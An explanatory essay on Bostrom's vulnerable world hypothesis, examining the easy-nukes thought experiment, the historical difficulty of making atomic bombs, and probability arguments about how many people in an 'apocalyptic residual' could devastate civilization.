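# The Easy-Nukes Thought Experiment and the Apocalyptic Residual

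## What the vulnerable world hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world order changes greatly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, named the hypothesis and first stated it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he released as a working paper in 2018 and published in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019. The best-known part of the paper is a thought experiment in which anyone can build an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. It illustrates one of the four kinds of danger that the hypothesis covers.

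### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, and Bostrom puts this down to luck, since he sees no sign that humanity has been especially careful.

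A technology counts as a black ball only if it destroys the civilization that invented it. European ships and weapons ruined many of the peoples of the Americas and Australia. Bostrom grants that the arrival of such inventions was something like a black-ball event for those peoples, but they had not invented the ships and weapons themselves. He knows of no civilization destroyed by its own inventions. The nearest cases are small populations such as the Easter Islanders, who, on Jared Diamond's much-disputed account, cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse.

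"Technology" here includes scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines, so a black ball need not be a weapon or even an object.

Bostrom admits that the urn metaphor obviously leaves out the hints real inventors get. If the color of every ball is a complete surprise, there is no point in trying to choose well. He suggests giving the balls textures that go with their colors, joining some of them with elastic bands, and replacing the single careful hand with a crowd of scuffling prospectors. People could then sometimes tell that a dangerous ball is near and reach for a protective one first.

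### The exact statement

The vulnerable world hypothesis can be stated loosely as "The urn contains at least one black ball". Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will sooner or later gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

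Because of the "unless" clause, a technology is a black ball only relative to a way of organizing the world. The same device might devastate a loosely governed world but do little harm in a tightly governed one. So a person can believe the hypothesis and still expect civilization to survive, and Bostrom says that it does not imply doom. A vulnerability is permanent unless someone develops affordable protection or people lose the ability to make the dangerous technology.

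The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, and he defines it by three features.

One is a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means using surveillance and interception to stop illegal acts before they happen. Bostrom considers a state's capacity limited unless the state can make it virtually impossible for any individual or small group on its territory to carry out an illegal act, particularly one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Even well-run states fall short of this standard, since murders still happen in them despite being illegal.

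The world also has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states see their vital security interests at stake. Scholars of international relations have long called this lack of an authority above states "anarchy". Bostrom extends the term to the lack of complete control over individuals, which he calls anarchy "at the bottom".

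The remaining feature is diversity of motives. The world has many actors, both people and states, with a wide and recognizably human range of aims. Many pursue money, power, status or comfort. A few belong to what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

Some vulnerabilities would call for far stronger policing, some for far stronger global governance, and some for both.

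### How much destruction counts

Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts for more than a decade. Today, 15% of the world's roughly eight billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of world population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. The Great Depression, by comparison with the economic threshold, cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom remarks that even the attacks of September 11, 2001 were insignificantly small by these standards.

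The threshold is severe but well below human extinction. Bostrom notes that one could define a stricter version of the hypothesis in terms of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He chose the lower threshold because he wanted to determine when the results of staying in the default condition become bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic changes needed to leave it. People would accept such changes to prevent disasters short of extinction. Someone deeply suspicious of government surveillance would presumably still want much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region, and someone attached to national sovereignty might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

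This reasoning supports a threshold somewhere short of extinction, but not 15% in particular. The destruction of a region could kill far fewer than 1.2 billion people and still, by the same reasoning, justify large changes. The exact figures are a convention. The lower threshold matters because it makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy than its existential version. An argument that some weapon would burn hundreds of cities could establish devastation in Bostrom's sense without settling whether humanity would recover.

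### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types and gives each a nickname.

- **Type 1 ("easy nukes"):** a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely.
- **Type 2a ("safe first strike"):** powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it.
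- **Type 2b ("worse global warming"):** a great many actors each have an incentive to do some slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- **Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"):** a technology carries a hidden risk, and the people who use it devastate civilization by accident.

Type 1 differs from both forms of Type 2 in whose behavior causes the trouble. During the Cold War, each superpower came to have nuclear forces that could survive an attack and hit back, so striking first offered little safety. In one Type 2 case, Bostrom imagines a world where submarines are easy to track and nobody can detect a missile launch. Whoever struck first would then survive relatively unscathed, and the other side would perish. Under those conditions, leaders with ordinary fears might start a war just to avoid being struck first.

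Type 2b vulnerabilities also arise from ordinary motives. Suppose the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is, so that the world faced warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or farmer could cause the disaster, but together they would, because driving and clearing land save people money and trouble, and nearly everyone responds to such incentives.

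In a Type-1 case, the incentives need not change at all. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, and only a person with very unusual values would do it at great personal sacrifice. The danger comes from the number of people who are able to. Bostrom notes that if only one in a million actors capable of a nuclear first strike would choose to launch one, a handful of nuclear powers would be no great cause for alarm. If a large part of humanity had that capability, the same tiny share would be many people.

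History and economics offer a fair amount of evidence about Type-2 dangers, which depend on what a typical state or consumer would do in a given position. Judging a Type-1 danger requires knowing about the most extreme human motives, and what people who have them would do with powers that nobody in their position has ever held.

A Type 0 catastrophe can happen without anyone having bad intentions or bad incentives. In one scenario, a physics experiment creates "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of exotic matter that then convert the whole planet into the same matter. Bostrom regards the chance of this as negligible on present analysis, but he gives a real example of such analysis failing. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the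 first atomic bombs, had earlier calculated correctly that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom observes that it was lucky the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the earlier one.

Bostrom's Type 0 covers only cases in which the people involved would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they expect the benefits to exceed the costs. If the Americans had known of a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway for fear of a German one, the case would fall under Type 2a, because rivalry would have driven the decision.

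### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, and adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable "to be at all confident" that it is false. He does not try to prove it, and he gives no probability or date. He names synthetic biology as a field where a black ball might turn up, but does not identify any existing technology as one.

Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance, and that the weight of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether it outweighs the dangers of surveillance or of a world government, which he acknowledges are serious but mostly leaves aside.

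The modest claim, that the hypothesis is not confidently false, is fairly easy to defend, because being confident that the urn holds no black ball would require knowing something about every technology not yet invented. That same breadth makes the hypothesis hard to test, and because it sets no date, another century of harmless invention would count only weakly against it. If the policy reason scales with the probability, the modest claim offers little guidance, since it fits both a 2% chance and a 60% chance, which would justify very different sacrifices. Bostrom's examples help readers understand the danger but do not show which of those numbers is nearer the truth.

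### Earlier versions of the worry

The fear that science might end the society that produces it is at least as old as the atomic bomb. Bertrand Russell (1945) was already writing about this in *The Atomic Bomb* three days after the destruction of Hiroshima. "Either war or civilization must end," he wrote, and he wanted an international authority to control all supplies of uranium and hold the sole power to make the new weapons. That November he told the House of Lords that atomic bombs would quickly become both deadlier and much cheaper, and asked whether a scientific society could continue to exist at all (Hansard, 1945).

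Editors at the online forum LessWrong treat this speech as arguably an early expression of the vulnerable world hypothesis. In Bostrom's scheme, though, it belongs mostly with Type 2a, because Russell feared war between great powers and wanted to abolish war. He was right that the bombs would grow more destructive, but they did not become cheap enough to spread widely. When Bostrom wrote, nine states had them, and no one believed that a non-state group ever had. Russell's plan for controlling uranium also relied on the weapon needing a scarce ore.

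Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn’t need us* that new technologies would let individuals cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale programs. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither to cause comparable harm. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought it would be worse than a bomb, which explodes only once, because engineered organisms and tiny robots could copy themselves.

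This is recognizably a Type-1 danger, and Joy also saw that ideas cannot be taken back once they are public. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should give up the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, as states had done when they renounced biological weapons. Bostrom calls a general halt to research a non-starter, but he agrees that it can make sense to forgo particularly dangerous lines of work, so the two differ less than their conclusions suggest. Joy also thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020.

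Three years after Joy, the cosmologist Martin Rees published *Our Final Hour*, titled *Our Final Century* in Britain. He put the odds that present civilization would survive to 2100 at "no better than 50-50", as quoted in the South China Morning Post. Crispin Tickell doubted the figure in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, his review of the British edition, and said he had more faith in human ingenuity.

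*A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), an article written to accompany the book, describes something very close to the apocalyptic residual. Rees imagined millions of people, each with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one person's irrational act or mistake could kill everyone. A loner with the mentality of someone who writes computer viruses would be enough, without an organized terror network. But Rees doubted that the world could ever reach that extreme. He thought that long before then, millions of people would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time, and society might corrode under repeated outrages that everyone knew nobody could prevent. Bostrom's definition covers this slower decline if it kills enough people or reduces economic output enough.

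Bostrom mainly added precision. Russell, Joy and Rees each described a catastrophe and urged people to avert it, but they did not specify exactly how much destruction would prove them right, or which features of the present world make it likely. Bostrom specified both. He also distinguished between the danger posed by a few people with terrible aims and the danger posed by normal people under bad incentives. He called the few the "apocalyptic residual", which made it natural to ask how many of them there are.

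## The easy-nukes story and the assumptions it rests on

Bostrom begins his thought experiment with a real event. On September 12, 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, often called the father of nuclear physics. Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more reactions. Both reactors and atomic bombs work this way.

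Bostrom then changes one fact of physics. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the story, Szilard realizes that a bomb can be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery arranged in a particular way.

Bostrom also has Szilard invent nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in 1933, though the argument does not depend on the date. Physicists discovered fission only at the end of 1938. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Atomic Patents* that the real Szilard did not know of it when he filed for a patent on the chain reaction, so his ideas were still extremely theoretical.

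### A secret that Szilard cannot keep

The fictional Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret, but others are bound to make it too. If he asks his colleagues to stop publishing without saying why, few will listen, but explaining would spread the dangerous knowledge. Meanwhile physics keeps advancing, and soon any inventive science student could work out the bomb. The real Szilard did ask colleagues to hold back their results in 1939, but the effort largely collapsed when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history.

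In the story, Szilard next wins over Albert Einstein, and the two write to President Roosevelt. They did this in real life too, but the real letter led toward the Manhattan Project, because the obvious response to a bomb that only a great power could build was to build it first. Szilard wanted the work to go faster, and when government money was slow to arrive in the spring of 1940, he drafted a letter for Einstein threatening that Szilard would publish an account of how a chain reaction could work, as The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* recounts. The fictional Szilard could never make such a threat, and getting the bomb first would not help his government if anyone else could have one a week later.

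In the story, the government tries to ban nuclear physics outside its own high-security laboratories. Roosevelt has to win political support for the ban, and the Supreme Court has to find it constitutional, although nobody can publicly explain the reason for it because the explanation would be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. If they succeed, universities close their physics departments, and the displaced students and professors wonder what the secret danger might be. Some of them figure it out. A few tell colleagues to impress them, and the colleagues tell others to show that they know. An opponent of the ban publishes the secret. Careless or disgruntled government employees leak it, spies carry it abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves.

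Bostrom makes a general point about probability in a footnote. A secret gets out if even one person publishes it, and if each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 people and a 1% chance each, that is 95%. Real people do not decide independently, and a shared horror of the bomb might keep many of them quiet, so the true figure could be much lower.

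### Two endings

Once the method is public, governments can only try to remove the materials it requires. At first, winning political support for this would be no easier than for closing physics departments, but the public would probably accept it after nuclear explosions in a few cities. Eliminating metal would be unrealistic because civilization can hardly do without it. Governments could ban glass production and confiscate windowpanes, but broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time. They could also seize batteries and magnets, but some people would hide theirs.

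In the meantime, many cities are destroyed by nihilists, extortionists, people seeking to avenge old defeats, and people who just want to see what would happen. Bostrom compares their motives to those of malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom, though he grants that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. His list is broader than his definition of the apocalyptic residual might suggest. An extortionist who destroys one city need not want civilization to end, but many such acts together damage civilization.

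People flee the cities, and everyone stops using electricity and glass. The authorities execute anyone they find with forbidden materials on the spot. To find them, they rely on paid informers, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. Society has left the semi-anarchic default condition, in which policing is limited, but only after losing its cities.

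In the pessimistic scenario, law and order break down, and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. The fighting might end only when society has collapsed so far that nobody can build a bomb from stored materials or scrap. Even then, survivors would remember how the bomb worked and pass the knowledge down. The danger would return as soon as their descendants could make sheet glass and electric generators again. Even if they forgot how the bomb worked, later physicists would rediscover it.

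### What made real bombs hard

Anyone who wants a real atomic bomb must both design it and obtain fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains the chain reaction. In the Manhattan Project, producing the material cost far more than designing the bomb. The project spent about $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, about 84% of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the fissile material, and only 4% to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein writes that the bomb was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, who told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

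Cost is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Los Alamos had some of the best physicists in the world, and their salaries hardly reflected how few people could have replaced them. Twenty years later, an American weapons laboratory tested whether less exceptional people could design a bomb.

The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment from May 1964 to April 1967. When it began, four countries had tested a nuclear bomb, and analysts who worried about how many more might follow spoke of the "Nth country". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory hired three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics, and asked them to design a nuclear weapon.

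The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, describes the project. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started it, and Robert Selden joined a year later. They could use the laboratory's computers and anything in the open literature, but no classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. The laboratory had expected the project to last a year, but it took three, with about three person-years of work. It ended with a design that the participants thought credible without a test. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, then told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

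In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) doubts the experiment shows that bombs are easy to design. Government censors removed the parts of the report that would settle whether the design worked. In what remains of the laboratory's own critique, reviewers wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein guesses that the device would have yielded a few kilotons at most, if anything.

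Records that the National Security Archive published in 2025 give some support to the opposite view. Frank introduced the participants' briefings to officials by calling the experiment a success, and a State Department announcement described the design as workable. So at least some insiders believed the design would work, but the technical evidence is still secret. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

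Even if the design was sound, the participants had produced only a paper design. They reported that producing plutonium would be the main expense of an actual weapon. A typical estimate was $60 million for the necessary plants and about $10 million a year to run them, including pay for several hundred people. The design had taken three people working part-time. Wellerstein adds that making the parts and assembling them without being killed is far harder than drawing them.

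Ted Taylor, the subject of John McPhee's *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974), designed some of the smallest and largest fission bombs of the 1950s at Los Alamos. McPhee reports that most people in the nuclear world believed almost nobody could make a bomb without repeating the Manhattan Project. Taylor completely disagreed, and thought that design was hardly an obstacle. Some physicists with weapons experience thought that one person could build a bomb alone, but they assumed it would be made "with nuclear material stolen from private industry", which governments and companies had already spent fortunes producing.

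Taylor therefore worried most about how badly people guarded the material. In the 1960s he had visited a plant where enough plutonium to arm a small nation sat in a shack near a fence a person could vault. In the late 1980s he told the journalist David Sheff, in *Theodore B. Taylor*, that a homemade bomb had become easier to build, mostly because far more of the material was in circulation.

Taylor may have underestimated how hard bomb design is for other people. The physicist Freeman Dyson credited him with showing that one could design bombs "freehand" (quoted in the New York Times obituary reprinted by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation), and someone with that gift is a poor judge of what an ordinary person could manage. But his testimony and the Livermore experiment both suggest that getting fissile material was harder than designing a bomb. Taylor told McPhee he knew a way to make a crude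 bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it, and even that bomb needed plutonium. The physicist Michael Nielsen retells this in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) and says it is fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to produce the material.

### The energy in a kiloton

Energy accounts for little of the cost of a nuclear weapon. A one-kiloton explosion, roughly a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb, releases a little over 4 trillion joules, or about 1.16 million kilowatt-hours. That is roughly the electricity a hundred American homes use in a year. At a wholesale price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost about $58,000. Nielsen puts the cost at "on the order of $50,000".

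Actual weapons are cheaper still. Nielsen cites an estimate of $4.9 million in 1996 dollars for a B83, an American thermonuclear bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, and calculates that this is about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. A bomb can cost less than the equivalent electricity because the energy is already stored in the atoms, and its makers only have to release it. Similarly, the battery in Bostrom's story would only trigger the release of energy.

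These figures show that a cheap bomb would not break any law about energy, which removes one possible reason for thinking that easy nukes could not exist. But they give no reason to think that a cheap way of releasing the energy exists, and a newcomer could not buy a kiloton for $8,000, because the B83 came out of a mature industry with decades of experience. By Brookings' figures, the first four American bombs cost an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, about a thousand times as much as a B83.

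Nielsen warns against trusting intuition about whether any such shortcut could exist. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, predicted during the Second World War that the atomic bomb would never go off. To someone who did not know the physics, bringing two inert lumps of metal together would have seemed about as likely to destroy a city as connecting a battery to a piece of metal between sheets of glass.

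### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

Bostrom changes only one fact of physics, but his conclusion rests on at least five assumptions: the materials are common, the knowledge is simple, one person or a small group can make a bomb, the bombers do not need to coordinate, and there is no defense.

If the materials for a bomb are not common, the thought experiment describes roughly the actual world. Governments can guard a small number of plants and stockpiles, which keeps bombs out of most people's reach even though much about bomb design is public. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because any technique that needs less energy or a smaller plant would weaken this protection by making weapons material easier to get. He thinks slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that.

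If the materials were common but the knowledge was difficult, only a few specialists would be empowered actors, and their employers could screen them. Bostrom expects this to help in the first few years after some discoveries, before ordinary people master the technique. How long it would help depends on the kind of knowledge. A recipe that fits on a page will eventually leak, but tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and by working with others, spreads more slowly. Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people thought real understanding was much harder to transfer.

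Suppose instead that each bomb took 500 people to make. A would-be bomber would need 499 willing partners, any of whom could go to the police. The arithmetic that made the ban on physics fail would now work against the bombers. If each member had an independent 1% chance of giving the plot away, a group of five would keep its secret 95% of the time, and a group of 500 less than 1% of the time. An apocalyptic residual scattered thinly through the population would therefore have little chance of building a bomb. States and some large organizations still could, but they would have to want the destruction themselves.

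Even if one person can make a bomb, it matters that the bombers can act separately. Bostrom concedes that one person would find it extremely hard to build hundreds of bombs and get them to hundreds of cities without being caught. He expects hundreds of people to destroy one city each, without coordinating. If only a simultaneous attack could bring down civilization, they would have to conspire and risk exposure.

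Whether separate attacks add up to devastation depends partly on how quickly they come. The nuclear professionals whose remarks McPhee collected disagreed about how much a society could take. One thought people would have to live with a deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years. Another could imagine hundreds a year in the worst case. A third argued that society would absorb a certain number of deaths at a certain frequency, but perhaps not ten times the deaths at ten times the frequency. These were guesses made in conversation about kiloton-range bombs, but they suggest that a slow run of attacks might never kill 15% of the world's people. It could still meet Bostrom's economic threshold if fear kept the cities empty for long enough.

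The remaining assumption is that nobody has an adequate defense. If a cheap and reliable defense existed, easy nukes would be a serious crime problem that civilization could survive, but Bostrom thinks such a defense against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

A partial defense might help less than it seems to. One of McPhee's professionals recalled that trenches had protected soldiers from high-explosive shells in the First World War, and expected people to rediscover the uses of "dirt". Spreading out and digging in would save lives, but it would also mean giving up much of what cities produce, and that loss counts toward devastation by Bostrom's definition.

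### Ease of use and destructiveness

Most of these assumptions are matters of degree, and Bostrom explains how easy a technology must be to use to create a Type-1 vulnerability. The more destructive a single use is, the harder the technology can be to use and still devastate civilization. He compares three variants.

In "very easy nukes", any halfwit can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. "Moderately easy bio-doom" also requires five semi-skilled people working for a year, but they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release.

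A rough way to compare these is to divide the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's threshold by the deaths from one attack, which gives the number of attacks needed to reach the threshold through deaths alone. The death tolls for the two nuclear cases below are illustrative round numbers, not Bostrom's.

| Variant | Work for each weapon | Assumed deaths per attack | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
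| Very easy nukes | One person, one afternoon | 2 million | 600 |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five people, one year | 50,000 | 24,000 |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five people, one year | Over 1.2 billion | 1 |

Bostrom says the first variant would definitely be a civilizational vulnerability. Six hundred afternoons of work is very little, and the people doing it would not need to know about one another.

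Bostrom is less sure about the second, which "might not quite" qualify. On the numbers above, it would take 120,000 person-years to reach the death threshold. Each team would also have to stay together and escape notice for a year, which gives the police time to find it and its members time to change their minds. Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might well be spared, although a well-resourced group such as Al-Qaeda in 2001, or the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1995, would become much more dangerous. His hesitation seems right, because the economic threshold could come sooner if fewer deaths were enough to make people abandon cities in general.

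The third variant crosses the threshold because a single group needs to succeed only once. Bostrom thinks that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. He notes that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them. This is good evidence that some organized groups want to kill on a large scale, but weaker evidence that they would release something likely to kill their own members and the people they claim to fight for. Bostrom's prediction of a few years depends on at least one group being willing to do that.

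The third variant also removes the chance to learn from an attack, because new policing would come too late after a release that kills billions. With easy nukes, Bostrom expects that the loss of a few great cities would create strong public support for drastic policing, and governments might then act before hundreds more were lost. This possibility affects the chance of leaving the world's default condition in time, but it doesn't change which variants count as vulnerabilities, because Bostrom defines a vulnerability by what happens if the world stays in that condition.

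## Why a very small share of people would be enough

A bomb that anyone can make does harm only if somebody sets it off. Bostrom argues that the world's eight billion people could include thousands who want to destroy a city, even though they would be a very small share of the population.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom makes the argument in one dense paragraph and adds a point about deterrence later. Laid out in full, it runs:

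1. Human character and circumstances vary so much that for any action, however reckless, immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it.
2. A randomly selected person therefore has a small but real chance of wanting to destroy a city.
3. The population is very large, so the number of people who want to do it will be close to that chance multiplied by the population.
4. If the weapon is easy enough to make, many of the people who want to use it will be able to.
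5. The threat of punishment will not stop them.
6. So hundreds of people will each destroy at least one city, and together they will devastate civilization.

Step 3 relies on the law of large numbers. Over many independent trials, the share with a given result tends to get close to the chance of that result in a single trial. A fair coin may well land heads in seven of ten tosses, but over ten million tosses the share of heads will almost certainly be very close to half. If each of eight billion people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to destroy a city, the expected number who want to is 8,000, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300.

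Bostrom writes that his conclusion "almost follows" from the law of large numbers and a plausible assumption about motives. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the assumption, because the law only converts the chance that a given person belongs to the apocalyptic residual into an estimate of how many such people exist. The chance itself has to be estimated separately. At one in a billion, the world would have about eight such people, but at one in a hundred billion it would probably have none.

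Bostrom expects that some people would choose to destroy a city because they might have so many different reasons for doing so. He adds people with ideological hatreds, delusions or mental illness to the nihilists, extortionists and avengers in the easy-nukes story. He also expects the first attack to make later ones more likely, because destroying a city would then be a "culturally salient affordance", an option that everyone knows about and can picture. Estimates made before the first attack of how likely each person is to destroy a city could therefore be too low. The first attack would also frighten governments into stricter policing, so the number of later attacks would depend on whether imitators or the police moved faster.

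Bostrom argues that if a technology is destructive enough, the threat of punishment would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator. The apocalyptic residual consists of people who act even if they will suffer greatly for it, so harsher punishment does little to deter them. Punishment could still stop people with milder motives. An extortionist wants to live to spend the money, and the threat of execution may deter someone who is only curious. Bostrom seems to allow for this in his estimate. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "undeterrable" residual, which would exclude anyone whom punishment could deter.

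### Eight thousand attackers

One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000 people. Bostrom says civilization could not endure if each of them destroyed a city. If all 8,000 succeeded, each would have to kill an average of 150,000 people to reach his threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, or 15% of the world's people.

*The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* puts the immediate and short-term deaths from the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki at more than 200,000, or about 100,000 per bomb. At that rate, 8,000 attacks would kill 800 million people, a tenth of the world's population, which is well short of the threshold. Reaching it would take somewhat bigger bombs, denser targets or more attackers. Bostrom's main example is a hydrogen bomb that could ruin a whole metropolis, and 8,000 attacks with bombs that powerful would be more than enough to reach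 the threshold.

The assumption that everyone succeeds matters more. Suppose that only one in ten of the willing could actually make the weapon, and that only one in ten of those went through with it and escaped the police. The 8,000 would shrink to 80. The fewer attackers there are, the more each must destroy:

| Successful attackers | Deaths needed per attack |
|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | 150,000 |
| 800 | 1.5 million |
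| 300 | 4 million |
| 80 | 15 million |

Bostrom speaks of "hundreds" of destroyed cities. If there were 300, killing 15% of humanity would require 4 million deaths in each, and few cities have that many people. *Global Metro Monitor 2014* (Parilla, Leal Trujillo, et al., 2015) found that the 300 largest metropolitan economies held 20% of the world's population, or roughly five million people each on average. Attackers who struck only those places would have to kill three out of every four residents. One bomb per metropolitan area would hardly do that, since most large metropolitan areas are spread out and many residents would flee.

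The economic threshold is easier to reach. Parilla and colleagues calculated that the same 300 metropolitan areas produced 47% of world output in 2014, and *Global Metro Monitor 2018* (Bouchet, Liu and colleagues, 2018) still put the share at nearly half. Destroying all of them would directly cause almost the 50% fall in world GDP that Bostrom requires. Losing their ports, banks and suppliers would also reduce production nearly everywhere else, and people would start leaving the remaining cities. Bostrom also requires the fall to last more than a decade. People rebuild after an ordinary war, but in the easy-nukes world few investors would fund a new downtown, because the bomb would be just as easy to make as before.

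If attackers did not coordinate, some would choose the same target. If 300 people each picked one of the 300 metropolitan areas at random, they would hit only about 190 of them. Hitting 95% of the areas would take about 900 people, which is well within a residual of 8,000 but far more than a residual of 80.

Famine might also kill far more people than the explosions. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, though Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and milder effects. If Xia's team is right, burning a few hundred cities might pass the 15% threshold even if fewer than 4 million people died directly in each. But these estimates are for wars, in which the cities burn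 at nearly the same time. Separate attacks spread over many years would put less smoke into the air at once.

So the easy-nukes conclusion is fairly secure with thousands of attackers, mainly because of the economic threshold. Dozens of attackers would still do horrible damage to civilization, but we can't conclude from the numbers that they would devastate it in Bostrom's sense.

### When one use is enough

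If a weapon can devastate civilization in a single use, the danger depends on whether anybody attacks rather than on how many people do.

The formula for the chance that a secret leaks also applies here. If *N* people can use such a weapon and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the probability that all of them refrain that year is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

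If each of 100,000 empowered actors has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, the risk of at least one attack is about 9.5% in the first year. Over ten years, or a million person-years, the risk is 63%. The table shows how quickly the risk changes with the number of people, at the same annual chance per person.

| Empowered actors | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---:|---:|---:|
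| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

While the risk is small, giving ten times as many people a destructive power makes the risk about ten times as large. As the number keeps growing, catastrophe becomes nearly certain. Bostrom therefore worries more about how widely such a power spreads than about how wicked people are in general. Letting a thousand carefully chosen specialists have it might be an acceptable risk for a while, but letting a million ordinary people have it would not be, even if they were just as peaceable as the specialists.

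The same calculation applies to accidents, which require no apocalyptic residual. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagined a world of 10 billion people in which only 500 have a "doomsday button". If each had a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake in a decade, the chance of catastrophe would be 99% per decade. In a version in *Error and Terror*, all 10 billion people have the button, and each has only a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of pressing it by mistake. The expected number of presses is then 100, and the chance that nobody presses it is practically zero. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that a Type-0 vulnerability could be viewed as the limiting case of Type 1, with zero ill-intentioned people needed.

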